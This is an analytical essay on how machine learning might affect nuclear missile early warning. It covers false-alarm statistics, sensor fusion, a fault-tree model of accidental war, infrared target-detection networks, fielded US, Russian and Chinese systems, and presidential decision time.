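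### How far to believe an alarm

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for almost never happens. Bayes' rule shows by how much. If A is an attack and W a warning, the probability of an attack given a warning is:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)]

The numerator is the chance that an attack happens and the system reports it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance of a warning without an attack. Over a long period, the fraction equals the share of alarms that are real.

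Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives 100 false alarms a year, somewhat below the American average for ambiguous detections, and the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years, the system would give about 100,000 false alarms and one real one, so about one alarm in 100,000 would be real. If engineers cut the false alarms tenfold, about one in 10,000 would be real. That is a large improvement because it leaves a tenth as many occasions for a mistake, but an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would still be right about 9,999 times out of 10,000.

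P(A), the base rate or prior, is the chance of an attack estimated before looking at sensor data. It is much higher in a crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in ten over 13 days, the usual length given for the Cuban missile crisis. In that time, the first system would produce about 3.6 false alarms on average, and the improved one about 0.36.

| Illustrative chance of attack | Share of alarms that are real, at 100 false alarms a year | Share that are real, at 10 a year |
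|---|---|---|
| Calm: 1 in 1,000 over a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Crisis: 1 in 10 over 13 days | 1 in 37 | about 1 in 5 |

In the crisis, the better detector gives leaders fewer false alarms and more reason to believe each alarm. That added confidence is justified if their estimate of the chance of an attack is right, but they don't know the true chance and may be badly wrong about it. If it was one in 1,000 over those 13 days, only about one in 360 of the improved system's alarms would have been real, but leaders who assumed a chance of one in ten would have believed that one in five was real. The better detector would have made their error about the enemy's intentions more dangerous, although it would also have given them fewer alarms to misjudge.

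NORAD's procedure had a version of this weakness. In an appendix to their article, Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning its view of how likely an attack was. Any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so intelligence that an attack was likely, combined with one false alarm from a satellite, could meet the standard without any missile in the air. In a nuclear crisis, NORAD could also count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

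### Fewer false alarms without more misses

A better detector can reduce false alarms without the extra misses caused by raising the threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system scores 10,000 harmless flashes a year. Their scores form a bell curve, and the scores of real launches form a second one of the same width, centred four standard deviations higher. A threshold that lets through 1% of the harmless flashes gives 100 false alarms a year and misses about 5% of launches. Raising it until only ten false alarms remain increases the misses to about 18%. A better detector that puts the curves five standard deviations apart would miss only about 3% of launches with the same ten false alarms. A claim that AI has reduced false alarms should therefore include the miss rate at the same threshold.

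The harm from misses depends on the size of the attack. If the system had an independent 18% chance of missing each missile, it would detect most of a hundred-missile attack but could miss a single-missile attack entirely. A high threshold is therefore safer against a massive strike than against a small one. Jamming, or anything else that hid a whole missile field, would remove that protection because the misses would no longer be independent.

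The US military balances speed against false reports differently for different kinds of missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. Commanders accept more false reports of short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region in exchange for faster warnings, but warnings to the president about an attack on North America must be "unambiguous". According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

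### When two sensors agree

The main American safeguard is dual phenomenology, which means checking a warning with two types of sensors that rely on different physics (infrared satellites and ground radars). Each sensor's report multiplies the odds of an attack by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if there is an attack than if there is not.

Suppose a satellite report and a radar report of a launch are each 1,000 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. If their errors are independent, the two reports together multiply the odds of an attack by a million. Now suppose that one in ten of the satellite's false alarms comes from a fault that also makes the radar give a false report. Once the satellite has reported a launch, a matching radar report is only about ten times more likely in an attack than in a false alarm, so the two reports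 together multiply the odds by about 10,000. The shared fault reduces the multiplier by 99%, even though each sensor is as accurate as before.

On 3 June 1980, officers had independent data to check the alarm against. The satellites and radars that watched for submarine missiles sent data straight to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. The displays of the direct data were empty, the numbers from NORAD changed without any sensible pattern, and different posts saw different attacks. Officers dismissed the alarm within minutes. Forden finds that satellite data showing no massive attack resolved three of four major alarms, including those of 1979 and 1995. In the fourth, the Soviet alarm of 1983, the satellite itself caused the error.

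Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that dual phenomenology cannot prevent errors that arise outside the sensors, such as those caused by a bad chip. It also cannot prevent false alarms from real events that look threatening to both types of sensor, such as the launch of a long-range missile carrying a conventional warhead.

AI could weaken the safeguard of checking satellite warnings against radar if engineers used one model to combine the data from both into a single score. A mistake in that model would affect the interpretation of both sensors. Separate models could also share errors if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks, or if a satellite alert made the radar model more likely to report a missile. An officer might then mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

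Fusion could still help, because a well-built model could learn which errors tend to occur together and give less weight to agreement in those cases. A simple rule that two sensors must agree does not do this. But satellites and radars fail together so rarely that the model would have to learn about such failures mainly from simulations. A safer design would keep the original feeds on separate displays and add the fused score as one more piece of evidence. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare direct sensor data with NORAD's version, under most conditions, before alerting bomber crews. Replacing the direct displays with a fused score would remove that check.

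### A model of accidental war

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often false alarms might lead to a nuclear launch by the United States or Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine into a disaster. In calm periods, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it reaches a threat assessment conference, then rises to a missile attack conference, and a leader then decides to launch. In a crisis, an ordinary display-level alarm can also lead to a launch if nobody explains it before the time for a decision runs out. The model also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for a strike by the other.

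In the model, alarms follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate. Multiplying each alarm rate by the probabilities of the steps that must follow gives the rate for one route, and adding the rates for all routes gives the total. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time needed to explain one. With a typical y of 3.5 minutes, about 75% of alarms are still unexplained after one minute and about 1% after 16. The calculation is repeated 10,000 times with different inputs to show how uncertainty about them affects the answer.

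The average estimate is a 2% chance of such a launch per year, and the median is 0.9%. The 90% range is 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. History does little to narrow these estimates because, by the paper's test, 37 years without such a war would rule out only an average estimate above about 8% a year.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader who receives a convincing false alarm will launch. No leader has ever done so, so the estimate starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusts for relevant cases. It includes no cases from a crisis, which leaves the average at 50%. It includes one from calm periods, Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995, which lowers the average to one third. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin probably never faced that decision, the calm-period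 figure should return to 50%. These figures reflect a lack of evidence and are almost no guide to how leaders would behave.

The crisis figures are nearly as uncertain. The most likely value for the yearly chance of a crisis, 2%, comes from counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years. The false alarm rates are American figures from 1977 to 1983, which the paper applies to both countries up to 2012.

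On the model's logic, halving future threat assessment alarms should roughly halve the calm-time risk from ordinary false alarms. One result seems to suggest a smaller benefit, since lowering the model's false alarm rate reduces the estimated risk by less than the same proportion. The model estimates the chance of an alarm reaching the president from the number of past alarms that did not. Fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers can stop one, so the estimated danger of each alarm rises. But this result comes from changing the rate for the whole period since 1975, to allow for doubt about what it had been. A detector introduced now would leave the past record unchanged, so it would not raise the estimated danger of each alarm in this way.

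Better classification might achieve about that much if the causes of 1979 and 1980 were typical, though four cases are very few to judge from. It could help more in a crisis, when unexplained display-level alarms are dangerous in themselves in the model. Barrett and colleagues also tested changes that need no new detector. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each took its forces off high alert half the time, and the other could not tell when, the risk would fall to 0.5%.

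## Machine learning in the detection of missile launches

A chain of software turns the heat detected by a satellite's telescope into a report on an officer's screen. This chain produces the everyday ambiguous detections that a better classifier could reduce. Machine learning could take over or assist parts of the chain, but it would help much more with some steps than with others.

### From plume to alarm

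The best-documented example is the American Defense Support Program (DSP), which launched its first satellite in 1970. According to Forden and colleagues, each satellite spun once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the Earth. Each reading covered a square roughly a kilometre wide. The detectors admitted narrow infrared bands at 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, which excluded most reflected sunlight, as on Oko. A learned model does not improve that choice of bands, but it could compare several bands at once if the sensor recorded them separately.

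The next step is to subtract the background. A digital filter on the DSP satellite removed the part of the signal that varied slowly across the scene and kept the abrupt changes. This method is quick and predictable, but it also keeps the bright edges of clouds. A neural network trained on recordings of the Earth could learn how cloud edges and coastlines usually look at a given hour and season, then subtract the predicted scene.

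The satellite then compared what was left with a fixed threshold and sent everything above it to the ground. The sensor's own noise hardly affects the detection of a large missile. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) considers an intercontinental missile viewed from geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up. The plume's signal is some 780,000 times stronger than the noise, so detection is practically certain even with a threshold that noise alone crosses only once in a million readings. But a satellite that takes around 200 million readings in each ten-second sweep would still produce about 200 false signals per sweep, which is too many. Clouds and sunlight, which the calculation leaves out, would add more.

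Comparing readings over time removes most of these natural signals. DSP software checked each bright square against the readings ten seconds earlier and later. In most cases, a real missile moved to another square between readings, while a natural signal hardly moved. A network can examine a longer run of frames together and pick out an object too faint to cross the threshold in any one of them. Conventional software can do this too, but its programmers have to specify in advance how the object will move.

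Once the software has a track, it has to identify the rocket. It usually compares the track's direction, changes in brightness and the length of each stage's burn with stored profiles of known missiles. A classifier could find differences between missile types that nobody thought to put in a profile, if the sensor recorded them.

Predicting the impact area is mostly a problem of mechanics. While the engines burn, every second adds speed and range, which is why the early track of a Soviet missile in March 1980 could point to Alaska or Oregon. After burnout, gravity determines the path and standard equations give the landing point, though an error of one metre per second in the measured speed of a long-range missile moves the predicted landing point by several kilometres. A model that recognised the missile type early could estimate when its engines would stop and so narrow the area sooner,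 but after burnout it could not improve much on the equations.

Radar detects a missile after satellites do, and software then matches the satellite and radar tracks by time, position and velocity. A learned model might do this better in a large attack, when hundreds of tracks overlap. Showing officers the recorded launches most like the new signal would probably help them assess the result more than a score of 0.97 alone, because they could check the comparison themselves.

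### A neural network for small moving targets

Published research concentrates on the middle of this chain, where software has to find a few moving pixels against cloud, sea or land. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey, defines a small target as typically covering less than 9 by 9 pixels, and a dim target as one whose signal is less than three times the local clutter.

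*FeedbackSTS-Det* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a network for this task and lists missile warning as one of its uses. The network takes a short run of frames, ten in the main comparison, and maps the pixels that belong to a target. Its basic operation is convolution, which slides a small grid of learned weights over the frames and combines each pixel with its neighbours in space and time. Five encoder layers condense the frames into coarser summaries, and four decoder layers restore them to full size. The encoder passes information from earlier frames to later ones. The decoder passes it from later frames to earlier ones, so a clear view of the target in frame eight can correct a doubtful one in frame three.

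Because a satellite moves while it records, the same cloud edge falls on different pixels in successive frames. The network lines frames up before combining them, using deformable convolutions, whose grids can shift to follow displaced features. It skips frames to save computing and reach further back in time. With an interval of two, the odd-numbered frames form one group and the even-numbered another. The network aligns frame 3 with frame 1 and frame 5 with frame 3, then puts the sequence back in order. A moving target travels further between frames 1 and 3 than between 1 and 2, which should make the target easier to separate from slow cloud.

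Targets take up so little of each image that a network could label more than 99% of pixels correctly by calling everything background. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their network on overlap, a measure that gives a score of zero to a network that finds nothing. Overlap is the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true targets, divided by the number that either covers.

The network was tested on two public datasets. The harder one, IRSatVideo-LEO, has 91,022 images in 200 sequences and combines real satellite images with simulated satellite motion. The table compares two settings of the network with three of the other methods tested.

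| Method | Targets detected | False pixels per million |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Hat, a classical filter for single frames | 27.5% | 3.26 |
| 4DISDT, a mathematical separation of target and background over several frames | 78.2% | 1.81 |
| ResUNet_RFR, an earlier neural network for several frames | 90.8% | 6.02 |
| FeedbackSTS-Det, interval of two | 95.3% | 0.55 |
| FeedbackSTS-Det, interval of four | 96.5% | 3.07 |

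At an interval of two frames, the new network makes fewer errors of both kinds than these older methods. At an interval of four, it finds slightly more targets but with more than five times as many false pixels. The size of its lead is less certain, because Huang and colleagues retrained the competing networks under identical settings and a few failed completely, including one that marked about half of all pixels as targets. The competing networks might have come closer with better tuning. Another test of the two-frame interval on the same collection gave 96.3% detection and 1.19 false pixels per million, so modest changes in the test can double the false alarm rate.

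This is a long way from operational warning. A DSP-style scan of 200 million squares, at 0.55 false pixels per million, would produce about 110 false pixels every ten seconds, or nearly 40,000 an hour. The American system had about 140 ambiguous detections a year around 1980. To match that, later processing steps would have to reject all but roughly one in 2.5 million false pixels. Tracking would reject many, since random false pixels do not line up along a missile's path, but Huang and colleagues did not test tracking or anything after it. They also did not measure false alarms per year, which a warning centre would need to know.

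The 95% detection rate for targets is measured frame by frame, and a missile whose engines burn for three minutes would appear in many frames. A few scattered misses would therefore hardly matter, but several misses in a row under thick cloud could.

The benchmark task also differs from detecting an intercontinental attack. A large missile's plume is very bright, and the difficulty is telling it apart from other bright things. These networks are designed for faint objects, so in early warning they would be most applicable to missiles with weak plumes or missiles whose engines have stopped. Huang and colleagues warn that their network may be unreliable with extremely dim targets, strong clutter or fast-moving objects.

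### Thousands of launches and no attacks

The United States has enough recordings of missiles to make a respectable training set for recognizing rockets. Its main warning satellites today, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), have detected thousands of missile tests and real launches, according to Defence Connect's *BAE Systems to enhance ground systems for US Space Force*.

Data on past missile launches include no nuclear attacks. Test launches mostly come from a few known ranges, one or two at a time, and the missiles launched in wars have been conventional. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, shares Messmer's concern that AI has no real nuclear conflict to learn from. The concern applies most strongly to models that assess a whole attack. The physics of a missile's exhaust plume is the same in war as in a test, so a model that only detects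 plumes should lose less accuracy when it is trained on tests and used in war.

Engineers simulate recordings when real ones are scarce. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) reports that public infrared collections for military use are still limited in size, variety and labelling. The researchers therefore used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to make 20,000 artificial infrared scenes containing drones. They lowered the resolution to imitate real infrared cameras and included distorted images, because a detector trained only on clean images does not learn to cope with noise. The detector learned about the distortions they chose to include.

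Anyone simulating a nuclear attack has to choose how many missiles the enemy fires, from where, in what order, and what else is happening at the time. A Soviet programmer in 1983 would probably have simulated a massive American strike, and a classifier trained on that simulation might have learned to dismiss small ones. Testing the classifier on more output from the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because those simulated strikes would also be massive.

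Higgins suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. This would help if separate teams also wrote the simulations, but much less if those teams all relied on the same official estimate of the enemy's plans. Engineers can also keep difficult real cases, such as the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch, out of training and use them only for testing. There are too few of these cases to estimate an error rate, but a failure on one would show that the model can misjudge a real event.

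Ordinary background is the only thing warning satellites record in huge quantities, and a network can learn from it without labels. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) applies this idea to fires, which, like missile launches, appear as rare bright spots in infrared images of the Earth. The network first learns what normal scenes look like by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled images, then learns from labelled fires. The finished detector takes up less than a megabyte, so it can run on the satellite itself.

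The method depends on stored images. Forden and colleagues point out that DSP satellites processed their data in orbit and essentially discarded the detailed background. The Russians did nearly all their processing on the ground and could keep theirs, so in this respect the older Russian design left better material for machine learning.

### New missiles, new scenes and deception

Researchers have measured how much a detector's performance drops on unfamiliar data, though not with missiles. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained 14 neural networks on one collection of infrared images and tested them on others. One widely used network, DNANet, detected 91% of targets in new images from the collection it had trained on, with 13.9 false pixels per million. On a collection called NUDT, it detected 85%, with 121 false pixels per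 million, almost nine times as many. All 14 networks detected a smaller share of targets and produced more false pixels on NUDT than on the collection they had trained on.

DNANet, however, did better on a third collection than on its own data, with 96% detection and 3.8 false pixels per million, apparently because those images were easier. A change of data therefore does not always reduce performance. But the score on familiar data does not show whether it will, and the only decisive test of a missile-warning detector would be the event it is meant to detect.

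New missiles can cause such a shift. A booster with a shorter burn or a cooler plume would resemble fewer of the training examples. A new satellite has the same effect, because its sensor, altitude and viewing angle change how every missile appears. Unusual light, such as the reflected sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm, is harder to prepare for. In a crisis, countries also do things that are rare in the record, such as dispersing forces, holding exercises at short notice and perhaps firing large numbers of conventional missiles. A model that had learned to associate simultaneous launches with simulated nuclear attacks could then rate a conventional barrage as a likely nuclear attack.

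An enemy can also exploit what a classifier has learned. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines weapons that enter orbit and then fire a braking rocket to come down on a target. The attacker would launch them on ordinary satellite launchers, into orbits it had already used for real satellites. It would time the launches so that, at some point within 24 hours, all the weapons passed over their targets together. American satellites would detect every launch, but if the United States mistook the weapons for satellites, the earliest warning would come when the braking rockets fired. The method delays the attack after launch and suits only a few key targets.

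A classifier would offer little protection here and could make the deception more effective. It would correctly identify the rocket as a satellite launcher, with high confidence, but the danger depends on the cargo, and the plume carries almost no information about that.

Faking a launch is harder than disguising one, because a forger would have to imitate a plume's brightness in each infrared band, its duration and its movement. Computer scientists have often shown that small, calculated changes to an image can change a neural network's classification, but in most of those experiments they controlled each pixel exactly. Nobody on the ground has that control over a satellite image with pixels a kilometre wide, though an intruder in the computers that process the data might. A government could also mislead the network through its training data, since it decides how its own missiles fly in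 tests and could have them fly differently in war.

### What the United States has fielded

The United States is between two generations of warning satellites. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force retired the last two DSP satellites in September. SBIRS remains, with six satellites in geosynchronous orbit and two sensors aboard classified satellites in elongated polar orbits. The SBIRS figures come from MeriTalk, a technology news site, which attributes them to the successor programme, evidently by mistake.

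That successor is Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, or Next-Gen OPIR. According to Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, the first geosynchronous satellite was complete and available for launch in January 2026, with sensors designed for "faster and dimmer missiles". It still needs a rocket, and Outrocket's launch listing, *USSF-57*, gives a launch date of 2027. The two polar satellites may never fly. Defense Daily's *Space Force Again Moves To Terminate Next-Generation Missile Warning Polar Satellite Program* reports that the Space Force has spent more than $3 billion on them but proposed ending their programme in its fiscal 2027 budget request. The Space Force prefers new satellites in lower orbits.

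Those satellites are also late. The launch of the first six medium-orbit satellites has moved to fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Forecast Launch of First Six Epoch 1s Delayed Until Fiscal 2027*. For low orbit, the Space Development Agency ordered 72 missile warning and tracking satellites for $3.5 billion in December 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The first launches with some operational capability took place in September 2025, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. It estimates that the low-orbit network will cost $35 billion through fiscal 2029, and each satellite will need replacing after about five years. Launches resumed in July after delays (Novelly, 2026, *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms*).

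Dim targets are easier to detect from low orbits. *A Computational Framework* puts the signal-to-noise ratio there at about 900 times that in geosynchronous orbit. Having many satellites at different angles would also make it easier to recognise a reflection. However, a machine learning model trained on SBIRS recordings would be used with new sensors and a much faster-moving background, so its old error rates would no longer apply.

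The clearest public claim that American missile warning already uses AI comes from SciTec (2025), the contractor that developed new processing software called FORGE. The squadron that runs the warning satellites accepted the software on 23 September 2025. SciTec announced "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said that this dramatically increased sensitivity, letting operators detect stealthier threats sooner and track them longer. In its official announcement, Space Operations Command promises more speed and accuracy but does not mention AI. Space Systems Command likewise refers to better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection.

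The American warning chain probably now includes some machine learning component. Which steps it performs is not public, and neither SciTec nor the Space Force has given a detection rate or a false alarm rate. SciTec claims greater sensitivity, meaning fewer missed launches, but does not say whether false alarms have risen. Defence Connect expects the Next-Gen OPIR satellites to produce fewer false alarms, but that is a design goal.

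Official policy covers launch decisions more than detection. Higgins notes that the United States, France, Britain and China have promised human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and that Washington and Beijing issued a joint statement affirming this. These promises still allow a government to use AI to produce the warning on which the human decides. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, committing to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. That commitment still permits a machine-learning detector, provided that a person assesses its output.

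The Pentagon has also said that it wants to connect nuclear command to its wider data networks. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe its 2022 strategy for joint command and control, whose three parts are "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to "make sense", and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. This is a stated plan for combining and analysing information, not evidence that AI classifies missile launches.

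### Russia's Tundra satellites

Specialists disagree about whether Russia's newer warning satellites, called Tundra, can detect a missile against the background of the Earth or, like Oko, have to watch from the side, which is a more basic question than AI. In early 2022, Washington Monthly put the question to Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol, two of the specialists who had described Oko in 2000.

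Postol, a physicist at MIT, believes that Tundra satellites still have to look sideways. His evidence is indirect. He argues that Russia would need only two or three satellites if they could look down, but it has nine, each watching in turn for about two and a half hours. Podvig replied that the satellites "appear" to be able to look down. He offered no hard evidence, though much of it is probably secret.

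One weakness in Postol's argument is that nine satellites was the size of the old Oko design, and Russia had launched only five Tundra satellites by early 2022. Even a plan for nine Tundra satellites would not settle the matter, because a country might want spares or several views of the same missile field, which was one reason for Oko's nine orbits. Podvig's view is at least as plausible, but nobody outside the Russian military has shown it to be true. Satellites launched or lost since 2022 could have changed what the system can do.

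How much machine learning could help depends on whether Russia's Tundra satellites look sideways or down. If they look sideways, most of the background is dark space, and a clutter filter has little to remove. The weaknesses Postol describes then come from the viewing geometry. Each satellite covers a small strip of North America, detects missiles late, and cannot detect submarine launches elsewhere. Software cannot detect a missile outside the sensor's view. If the satellites look down, their software has to separate missile plumes from sunlit cloud and ground, which is the problem the new networks address. Postol proposes that the United States give Russia better infrared sensors, which was unlikely in 2022 and is hardly more likely now.

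Neither man mentioned AI in Russia's early-warning system. Russia could have added machine-learning software to its ground systems without any outwardly visible change, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Russia is not on Higgins's list of countries that have promised human control over nuclear launch.

### China

According to the US Defense Department's annual reports on the Chinese military, China has infrared warning satellites and large ground radars. The reports describe China's goal as "early warning counterstrike", the American label for a Chinese form of launch on warning. China publishes very little about the system, so this account relies on a rival's assessments.

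Chinese research on the detection software is much more open. Huang and most of the FeedbackSTS-Det team work at a university in Chengdu, receive funding from provincial and national science foundations, and have published their code. Their work shows that China has engineers who could build a learned detector for its warning satellites, but it does not show that the military has put one into service.

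## Whether faster warning gives leaders more time

Many people share Messmer's hope that AI would give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists this among AI's possible stabilising effects. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, promised leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Leaders will gain time only if analysis is what takes up the time now, they get to keep the minutes AI saves, and rival countries don't cancel the gain with faster weapons.

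### Half an hour from launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes an American response to Russian land-based missiles minute by minute. The last column of this table, which is not from Blair, gives a rough judgement of what determines how long each step takes.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The missiles rise until a satellite detects their exhaust | The missiles |
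| 1–4 | Warning teams assess the data and report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | Computers and analysts |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and connect advisers | People and telephones |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | People |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, and radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15 | People and the missiles |
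| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order out | People and communications |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles | People and launch equipment |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos | Launch equipment |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | The missiles |

The call that begins in minute 4 brings in the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They can advise the president, who alone can order a launch. Blair says some advisers have failed to join in time, in both exercises and real events.

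These times are one expert's estimates, though a 1975 RAND report posted by the National Security Archive (2019) supports part of the sequence. It estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. Blair estimates that the first ones would leave their silos after five minutes.

Published figures for the president's share of the half hour range from two minutes to 28, mainly because they measure different things. NTI, a US research and advocacy group, subtracts only the launch process from the flight time. That process takes two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves 28 or 18 minutes for everything else, including detection and briefing. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, also subtracts the time needed to assess the warning and finds that the president has two to three minutes at best. Blair's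 timeline allows seven, but waiting for radar confirmation that comes in minute 15 would leave only two, close to Lewis's figure.

### The minutes AI could save

Computers do most of their work between minutes 1 and 4, but some of that time is spent waiting for the satellite to observe the missile again and for analysts to check the result. AI might save a minute or two, and it could not save more than three. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, reach a similar conclusion about a large attack: "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes". But they think officials could use that time to consult advisers and compare options.

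A president who insists on radar confirmation might gain nothing from faster satellite analysis, because radars cannot detect a warhead until it rises above their horizon. This limit matters less if the radars detect the attack early. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculates that the United States would usually have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before impact. For a half-hour flight, that is five to ten minutes after launch, earlier than in Blair's timeline. If Podvig is right, radar confirmation would usually arrive before the briefing ended, so faster analysis and faster telephone calls would both let the president start deliberating sooner.

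A minute or two could still prevent a mistake. In the fault-tree model of accidental war, explaining an ambiguous alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average. Two extra minutes of checking would reduce the share of alarms still unexplained at the deadline by about 43% (1 − e^(−2/3.5)). If software helped officers find the cause of an alarm and reduced the average to 2.5 minutes, the share still unexplained after ten minutes would fall from about 6% to about 2%. On these numbers, AI would be more useful for explaining alarms than for raising them sooner.

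Alerting and connecting people takes five minutes, the longest step before the president starts to deliberate. Chambers and colleagues propose more reliable conference links, regular exercises for senior advisers, and a handbook on how a crisis with each nuclear-armed country might unfold. Advisers who already understood the options would not have to learn them during the call. They also support a visual display for the president, who might otherwise have to follow a nuclear attack by voice alone. According to 404 Media, Cotton has said that Strategic Command is developing AI-enabled decision tools for "time sensitive scenarios". A good display could help the president use the time better, but the briefing it would support lasts about one minute.

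AI might give leaders hours or days more by detecting preparations before a launch. A program that had learned the routine movements of another country's missile units could alert analysts when those movements changed. But a mistaken report of preparations on Monday could make a satellite's false alarm on Tuesday more convincing, since NORAD used to count such intelligence towards a high-confidence warning. Chambers and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in thinking that false alarms about preparations would do limited harm because they would lead only to planning and discussion.

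Better detection, which would require new sensors, could also add many minutes of warning where there is now hardly any. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Chambers and colleagues point out that a few minutes' notice of such an attack could let the president leave the target area, and might reduce the pressure to order a launch before being killed.

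### A fifteen-minute attack

Submarines can shorten the time for warning and decision by firing from close to their targets. Podvig estimated in 2006 that Russian submarine missiles would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, because Russian submarines did not patrol close to the American coast. American submarines could fire from much nearer to Russia, and their missiles would take 15 minutes or less.

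Russia does not publish how long its own procedures take. If they took as long as the American steps in Blair's timeline, a 15-minute attack on Moscow would go like this:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile, if one is watching that part of the ocean |
| 4 | Warning teams finish their first assessment |
| After 5 | A radar detects the missile |
| 9 | The leaders are on the call |
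| 10 | The briefing ends, and an order to launch would have to go out at once |
| 13 | The order reaches the missile crews |
| 15 | The first Russian missiles leave their silos as the warhead arrives |

The radar time comes from Forden and colleagues' estimate that Moscow could be destroyed less than ten minutes after radar first detected a missile from the Atlantic. With these step times, the leaders have no time to deliberate, and removing all three minutes of assessment would give them three minutes. Russian leaders could gain more time if they did not need to launch within the quarter of an hour.

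### Whether leaders would keep the time

With faster analysis, a government can keep the same deadline and think for longer, or it can act sooner. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI worry that AI would push leaders towards acting sooner and so increase the risk of miscalculation. Their paper is mainly about AI outside nuclear forces. In a conventional war, AI could speed up targeting and attacks until leaders had trouble following events, and a nuclear warning might then arrive when they had the least time to interpret it. They expect the danger to be greatest for Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes. France, China and India would take longer to launch, leaving more time to find a mistake.

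Chernavskikh and Palayer offer no measurements, and nobody has published an experiment that compares how leaders use minutes saved by AI. American officials' stated goals support both sides. Cotton spoke of giving leaders more room to decide, while Air Force and Space Force officials said in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* that AI could speed up decision cycles and the delivery of orders. Faster delivery could also help a cautious president. If sending an order took one minute instead of three, the president could wait until minute 19 to decide, but the same equipment would let a hasty president launch two minutes earlier. A government that wanted to protect the extra time would have to write it into its procedures, for example by forbidding officers to recommend a launch before radar had confirmed the attack.

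Rivals can cancel out the time AI saves by deploying missiles that arrive sooner. Cutting a missile's flight from 30 minutes to 25 removes more time than AI could save in the first assessment. Shorter flight times have also made armed forces want to fire sooner. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, excerpted by the National Security Archive, suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit American silos. The Soviet Union later came under similar pressure. The United States introduced the accurate Trident II submarine missile in 1989, and Forden and colleagues think this was an important reason for the Soviet Union to develop satellites that could watch the oceans.

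Chambers and colleagues expect manoeuvring high-speed weapons and advanced cruise missiles to reduce warning time again. There is little evidence that countries build such weapons because their rivals have improved their warning systems, and getting past missile defences is a sufficient reason to build them. Whatever the reason, leaders would have less time.

### Waiting for the first explosion

In Blair's timeline, the president must decide by minute 17 because silo missiles might not survive until minute 30. American submarines would not start launching missiles until minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads had exploded. A president who gave up the option of firing silo missiles early could still retaliate from submarines and would not face the minute 17 deadline.

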